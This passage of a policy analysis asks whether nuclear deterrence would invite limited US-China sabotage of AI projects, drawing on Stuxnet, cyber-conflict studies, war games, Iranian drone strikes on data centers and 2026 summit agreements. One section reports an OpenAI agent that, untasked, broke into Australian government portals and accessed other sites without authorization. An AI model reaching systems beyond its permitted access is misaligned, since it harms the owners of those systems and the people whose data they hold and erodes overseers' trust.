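The argument for applying the paradox is strongest for cyber sabotage. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) how the United States and China might behave if AGI were close or already here. A state that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems. Stokes writes that "Cyberattacks to sabotage AGI might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's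 Time To Consider Military Strikes*, 2026). This is close to the red-line model, in which a state attacks because it expects the conflict to stay small.

Stokes also advises Washington to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Wilkins's headline emphasizes bombing data centers, but proposing an exercise is very different from recommending a strike. The advice is evidence of how some strategists think, but only weak evidence of what a government would do.

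Stokes also doubts that building AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence at a reasonable cost. If leaders agree, they would see only a moderate gain in stopping a rival's project. This helps the case for the paradox, which depends on moderate stakes because a state with everything at stake would attack despite deterrence.

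The brinkmanship model suggests another way that deterrence could encourage sabotage. Kapur argues that Pakistan relied on India's fear of nuclear war to limit India's response to its attacks. A state that was losing the AI race could rely on the leader's fear of catastrophe in the same way. In the worked example, *r* would then depend on *p*, and sabotage would be most attractive when *p* was moderate. If the chance of catastrophe were only 0.1%, the victim might feel free to retaliate heavily (*r* = 15), which would leave the attacker worse off. At 0.5%, the victim might be frightened enough to limit its response (*r* = 2), and the attacker would gain. At 2%, the attacker would be too frightened to begin.

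All of this assumes the attacker judges the danger correctly. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) studies how smaller wars could draw in the great powers. Part of its model multiplies the chance of escalation by the chance that efforts to contain it fail. By that calculation, *p* in the example is 0.5% if 5% of attacks begin to escalate and leaders contain 90% of those. If leaders contain only 60%, *p* is 2%. A state that didn't notice the change would keep attacking, and ten attacks a year would carry an 18% risk of catastrophe each year.

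Kempkey and colleagues give some reasons to think this could happen. During the Cold War, leaders had direct communication and often hours to decide, and they recognized each other's nuclear red lines. AI could leave less time for decisions and fill a crisis with convincing false information. It could also help leaders manage crises. The paper's judgments are qualitative, so it does not establish which effect would be larger.

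### An unstable top and missing lower rungs

The paradox may not apply to AI because deterrence is not stable at the highest level of conflict. British and American aircraft collected radioactive particles that revealed the first Soviet nuclear test. Modern War Institute expects no comparable evidence to reveal the first superintelligence. That uncertainty could make governments spy more aggressively and build up their forces, but it could also make them less confident about striking first.

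States may sabotage each other even without stable deterrence. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but in a single round each side does better by sabotaging the other. The incentives get worse when Root adds repeated rounds, AI-enabled "wonder weapons" or the option of a preemptive strike. Root finds conditions in which the two might cooperate only after adding shared dangers, such as losing control of AI.

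A model of this kind mostly shows what follows from its assumed payoffs. But it does imply that an increase in sabotage would not by itself confirm the paradox, because rivals with no confidence in nuclear stability might also increase sabotage.

Cyberattacks and covert sabotage could also stop working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect governments and companies to protect major AI projects far better as the stakes rise. Large numbers of AI agents could find and fix software flaws, and better surveillance could expose infiltrators. If so, MAIM would rest entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which they call "dangerously unstable".

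This could be dangerous even if only some rivals lost their milder options. A state with weak cyber forces might have to choose between launching missiles and accepting a rival's AI progress, while stronger states still had other choices.

Suppose that hardening leaves a missile strike as the only attack that would work in the example, with *r* = 50 and *p* = 20%. The expected loss from attacking is then 250. A state that stands to gain 10 would no longer attack, but one that stands to gain 500 still would. Hardening would therefore stop the opportunistic sabotage that the paradox predicts, but not preventive attacks, which would be fewer and much more violent.

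This argument depends on defenders gaining more from AI than attackers do, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say nobody yet knows whether this will happen. They also do not rule out deterrence, because an unrestrained race would raise the risk of nuclear war too, and they cannot tell which risk is larger.

### What each explanation predicts

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of attacks, and a different response if nuclear escalation became more likely.

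| Explanation | When attacks are most common | What kind of attack | If nuclear escalation became more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear deterrence as a reliable cap | When both sides trust the cap | Frequent and small | Fewer attacks |
| Brinkmanship | When fear of escalation restrains the victim more than the attacker | Risky enough to alarm the victim | More attacks, up to a point |
| MAIM as the cap | While MAIM keeps states from racing | Espionage, theft and minor sabotage | Little change in espionage and theft |
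| Sabotage as enforcement | When a state approaches MAIM's red line | Mild at first, then harsher if the target continues | Less credible threats and more racing |
| Preventive attack | When a rival is about to pull far ahead | As large as the attacker thinks necessary | Little change unless the risk became very high |

Timing may be the easiest of these differences to observe. Stokes divides the approach to AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is on the cusp, one has it, and both have it. If nuclear deterrence reliably limited escalation, it would leave room for sabotage while both countries were pursuing AGI and again once both had it. Preventive attacks should cluster when one country is on the cusp. Stokes warns that the phases could blur together if AGI has no clear arrival date, and the two governments might then disagree about which phase they are in, so that one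 could see routine sabotage at a time when the other saw its last chance to act.

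## What does the record of sabotage, espionage and attacks on data centres show?

There is no well-documented case of a state sabotaging a rival's frontier AI project, so the evidence has to come from related cases: a long campaign against a nuclear program, two decades of hacking between states, and thefts, drone strikes and accidents that have involved AI. Each case's relevance to the paradox depends on whether both sides had nuclear weapons, whether deterrence between them was stable, and whether the conflict stayed limited.

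### Iran's nuclear program

Hendrycks and Khoja cite American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program as a precedent for MAIM. An early example was Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010. It destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, but Iran soon replaced them. Journalists traced the malware to the United States and Israel, which have never formally admitted to it. In April 2021, two days after an act of sabotage at Natanz that Iran blamed on Israel, the Iranian government announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

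In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran for twelve days, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire. International inspectors had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% just before the war, and afterward they could not verify where it was. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. The nuclear issue was still unresolved in September, when Washington and Beijing called on Iran to honor its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

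Iran had no nuclear weapons, so there was no mutual nuclear deterrence and the paradox does not apply. The conflict stayed limited for about 15 years and then turned into open war. This looks like preventive attack. The attackers started with mild steps and moved to bombs when those had not ended the program.

The record is a mixed precedent for MAIM. Iran has no known bomb, and sabotage probably delayed its nuclear program. But sabotage did not persuade Iran to abandon the program, and in 2021 Iran responded by speeding it up. The attackers also faced a much weaker state that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas anyone planning to attack Chinese or American data centers would have to consider nuclear retaliation. North Korea, by contrast, tested a bomb in 2006, and nobody has bombed its nuclear sites since, though the artillery it keeps within range of Seoul may explain this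 just as well as the bomb does.

### Whether cyberattacks escalate

Hacking provides a larger sample, including some cases between nuclear powers. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness counted cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011. They found incidents in only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals, and the incidents were mostly low in severity. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists escalation within cyberspace "but not yet out of it" as a feature of cyber conflict.

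Two cases come close to what the red-line model predicts. After Russian intelligence broke into American government networks in 2020, the United States imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats. In 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had been inside some US infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently preparing to disrupt them in a future crisis. In each case, both sides had nuclear weapons, neither could realistically disarm the other, and the conflict stayed far below war.

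But cyberattacks seldom escalate between other rivals either. American officials blamed Iran for attacks on US banks in the years after Stuxnet, and those did not lead to war. People may treat hacking as less serious than bombing. In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider gave Americans scenarios in which an attack did the same damage by different means. Respondents were less willing to escalate when the means was a cyberattack. If leaders think the same way, the expected harm from retaliation (*r* in the earlier example) is low for any cyberattack, and nuclear deterrence need not be the reason. However, a survey of the public is only indirect evidence about leaders, who have more information and more responsibility.

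War games come a little closer to real decisions. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer had 580 players handle a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. They varied whether a team had a cyber tool that worked against the rival's nuclear command system and whether its own system had a weakness. Players who learned of their own weakness did not rush to use nuclear weapons, though some wanted to delegate or automate the decision to launch. Teams with the cyber tool posed the greater danger, because they trusted it too much and planned more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces.

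The players became more aggressive when they were confident in their tools, which counts against the advice that states should build better cyber options to keep a conflict over AI under control. The effect may be weaker for attacks on data centres, because disabling one is a much smaller act than disabling a nuclear command system. But the same overconfidence could lead a government to wrongly expect a clean, limited attack.

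A report on cyber crisis games, republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), found that players responded more slowly and tentatively the less sure they were that a government was behind an attack. Doubt was greatest in the scenario involving Russia. An attacker that can hide its identity therefore has less retaliation to fear, whatever the nuclear balance.

All of this evidence comes from a period when cyberattacks were fairly weak weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) reviews why publicly known operations have mostly fallen short of what strategists expected, and argues that AI is likely to change the factors that have held them back, though not all to the same degree. If AI makes cyberattacks far more destructive, the old restraint may not last. *Red Kraken*, an exercise that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS)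 ran in July 2026, also relies on past behaviour. Members of two congressional committees played Washington, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. Such an agent can represent how China has behaved well, but it may not predict how China would behave if it thought it was about to lose a race to superintelligence.

### Stealing and copying AI

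The AI rivalry between the United States and China is most active in espionage. In a spring 2026 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Chinese groups were taking advanced AI from US developers on an "industrial scale", according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

The record includes ordinary theft of secrets and distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking files about the company's AI computing systems. In February Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Collecting answers this way breaks Anthropic's terms of use, but it takes no files, and developers everywhere use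 distillation on their own models. Whether it counts as theft is disputed.

Both countries have nuclear weapons, deterrence between them is fairly stable, and the conflict has stayed limited. But companies and governments also steal technology from allies, so the nuclear balance is not needed to explain the theft.

The United States has responded through courts and trade policy. In November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). There were also unproven allegations that month of Chinese spying around Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Beijing denied them, and American officials did not expect President Trump to raise them with President Xi Jinping, according to Stan's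 *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said they had not come up.

Copying may even make sabotage less likely, both because it could keep China close behind, as Delaney noted, and because an attacker that destroyed the models it was copying could no longer learn from them. If American companies stopped the copying, China would have more to gain from sabotage.

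### Attacks on data centers

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers in the Middle East. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes the strikes as a response to Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Amazon confirmed structural damage and power interruptions. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had hit the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

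Iran's drone strikes show that a state at war will treat commercial data centers as military targets, but they are not an example of the paradox or of a maiming attack. Only one side had nuclear weapons, the war was already open, and Iran's stated aim was unrelated to slowing AI research. Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations told Axios that she saw the attacks on infrastructure as a way to raise the cost of fighting Iran (*Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, 2026).

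A data center's location also affects how exposed it is to attack. Most American and Chinese data centers are at home, and Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* argues that this protects them from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. But in May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings warns that hardening such sites is expensive and may not stop a sustained attack by cheap drones.

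A large data center in the Gulf would be a tempting target for a state that wanted to slow American AI without attacking American soil. Bombing it would be a more serious escalation than hacking a data center, but less serious than bombing one in Virginia. If both sides believed that such an attack would stay limited, the stability–instability paradox would be most likely to lead to a physical attack between nuclear powers there. The likelihood would depend largely on whether Washington had promised to defend the site as if it were on American soil, and on how many Americans worked there.

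### An accident that could pass for an attack

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026), the agent was researching public spending on medicines for internal work at OpenAI. Nobody had told it to attack anything. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said that its models had accessed government websites without authorization during training and evaluation.

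Smalley and Greig report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) that the portal held private information but the agent did not reach individual medical records. Australian officials learned of the breach almost three months after it happened, and the public learned of it only in late September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. On October 2, OpenAI disclosed an intrusion into another Australian agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

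Australia is an American ally, and the incident ended with an apology and money for cyber defense. Suppose the agent had instead broken into a Chinese ministry during a crisis over Taiwan. Chinese investigators might well have traced the intrusion to a leading American AI company and concluded that Washington was behind it. If the company had told nobody, the American government would have sincerely denied involvement, and China might not have believed it.

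Most writing on attribution focuses on the risk that a victim will not know who attacked it. In the war games, this doubt made players hesitate, which is fairly safe. An accident like the Australian one could instead leave the victim sure of the wrong answer, and the games provide no evidence that a government would hesitate when it felt sure.

Governments can also see an attack where there was none. In November 2026, outages at Microsoft Outlook and several American banks raised fears of a cyberattack (ABC News, *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears*, 2026). Within days, officials told a House committee that there was "no indication" of a coordinated attack (CBS News' report on the hearing), but this was in peacetime.

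Sabotage of AI projects may go unreported partly because victims mistake it for ordinary failure. Stuxnet became public only because it spread beyond its target and outside researchers analysed it. A company whose training run was sabotaged might blame its own engineers, or it might discover the sabotage and keep it from investors. The lack of a known case is therefore only weak evidence that states have held back. If they have, the reasons may be mundane, such as that copying rivals' work has been more useful than destroying it, and that the United States can slow Chinese AI openly through export controls.

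### What players do when they think the race is ending

Nobody has lived through the final stage of such a race, so researchers have tried to simulate it. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants advise an American president in a crisis caused by advanced AI, and a simulated national security adviser leads the discussion. The scenarios range from Cyber Surprise to Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four sessions of the Robot Insurgency scenario, in which players formed the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president, and recommended a response.

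Two Moonshots is the scenario most relevant to preventive attack. In their report from the *Infinite Potential* series, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players who saw an advantage in moving first wanted a more aggressive response. This fits the role of *G* in the earlier example. It also suggests that arguments about whether superintelligence would bring lasting dominance could affect what governments do long before anyone builds it.

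These exercises are limited evidence of what real officials would do, because the players did not have to face the consequences of the policies they recommended. A few sessions also cannot show how often officials would choose to attack, and players may respond to what a scenario seems to call for. RAND's Rich Girven describes the series as a way to bring structured feedback into a policy area that is still largely speculative, which is a reasonable use for it. The exercises can reveal reasoning that officials find persuasive, including "we have to act first".

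### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI at several summits in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to build what the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two sides' accounts and found that they meant different things by this. Washington presented the summit as a set of practical deals, and Beijing as a doctrine for the whole relationship.

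Before the September summit in Washington, Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda. The two leaders ended the summit without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

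The incident channel would be most useful for accidents like the Australian one. Bessent wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly when one of its country's models is involved in a serious incident. But as of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government also can't send a warning until the company that caused the incident reports it, which took almost three months in the Australian case. A state that had carried out a deliberate attack could use the channel to blame a runaway model.

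Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That could reduce the risk of an AI system starting a conflict by itself, but it would not stop either president from ordering an attack on the other country's data centers. None of the AI commitments announced in 2026 rules out sabotage or espionage, or sets a red line for either.
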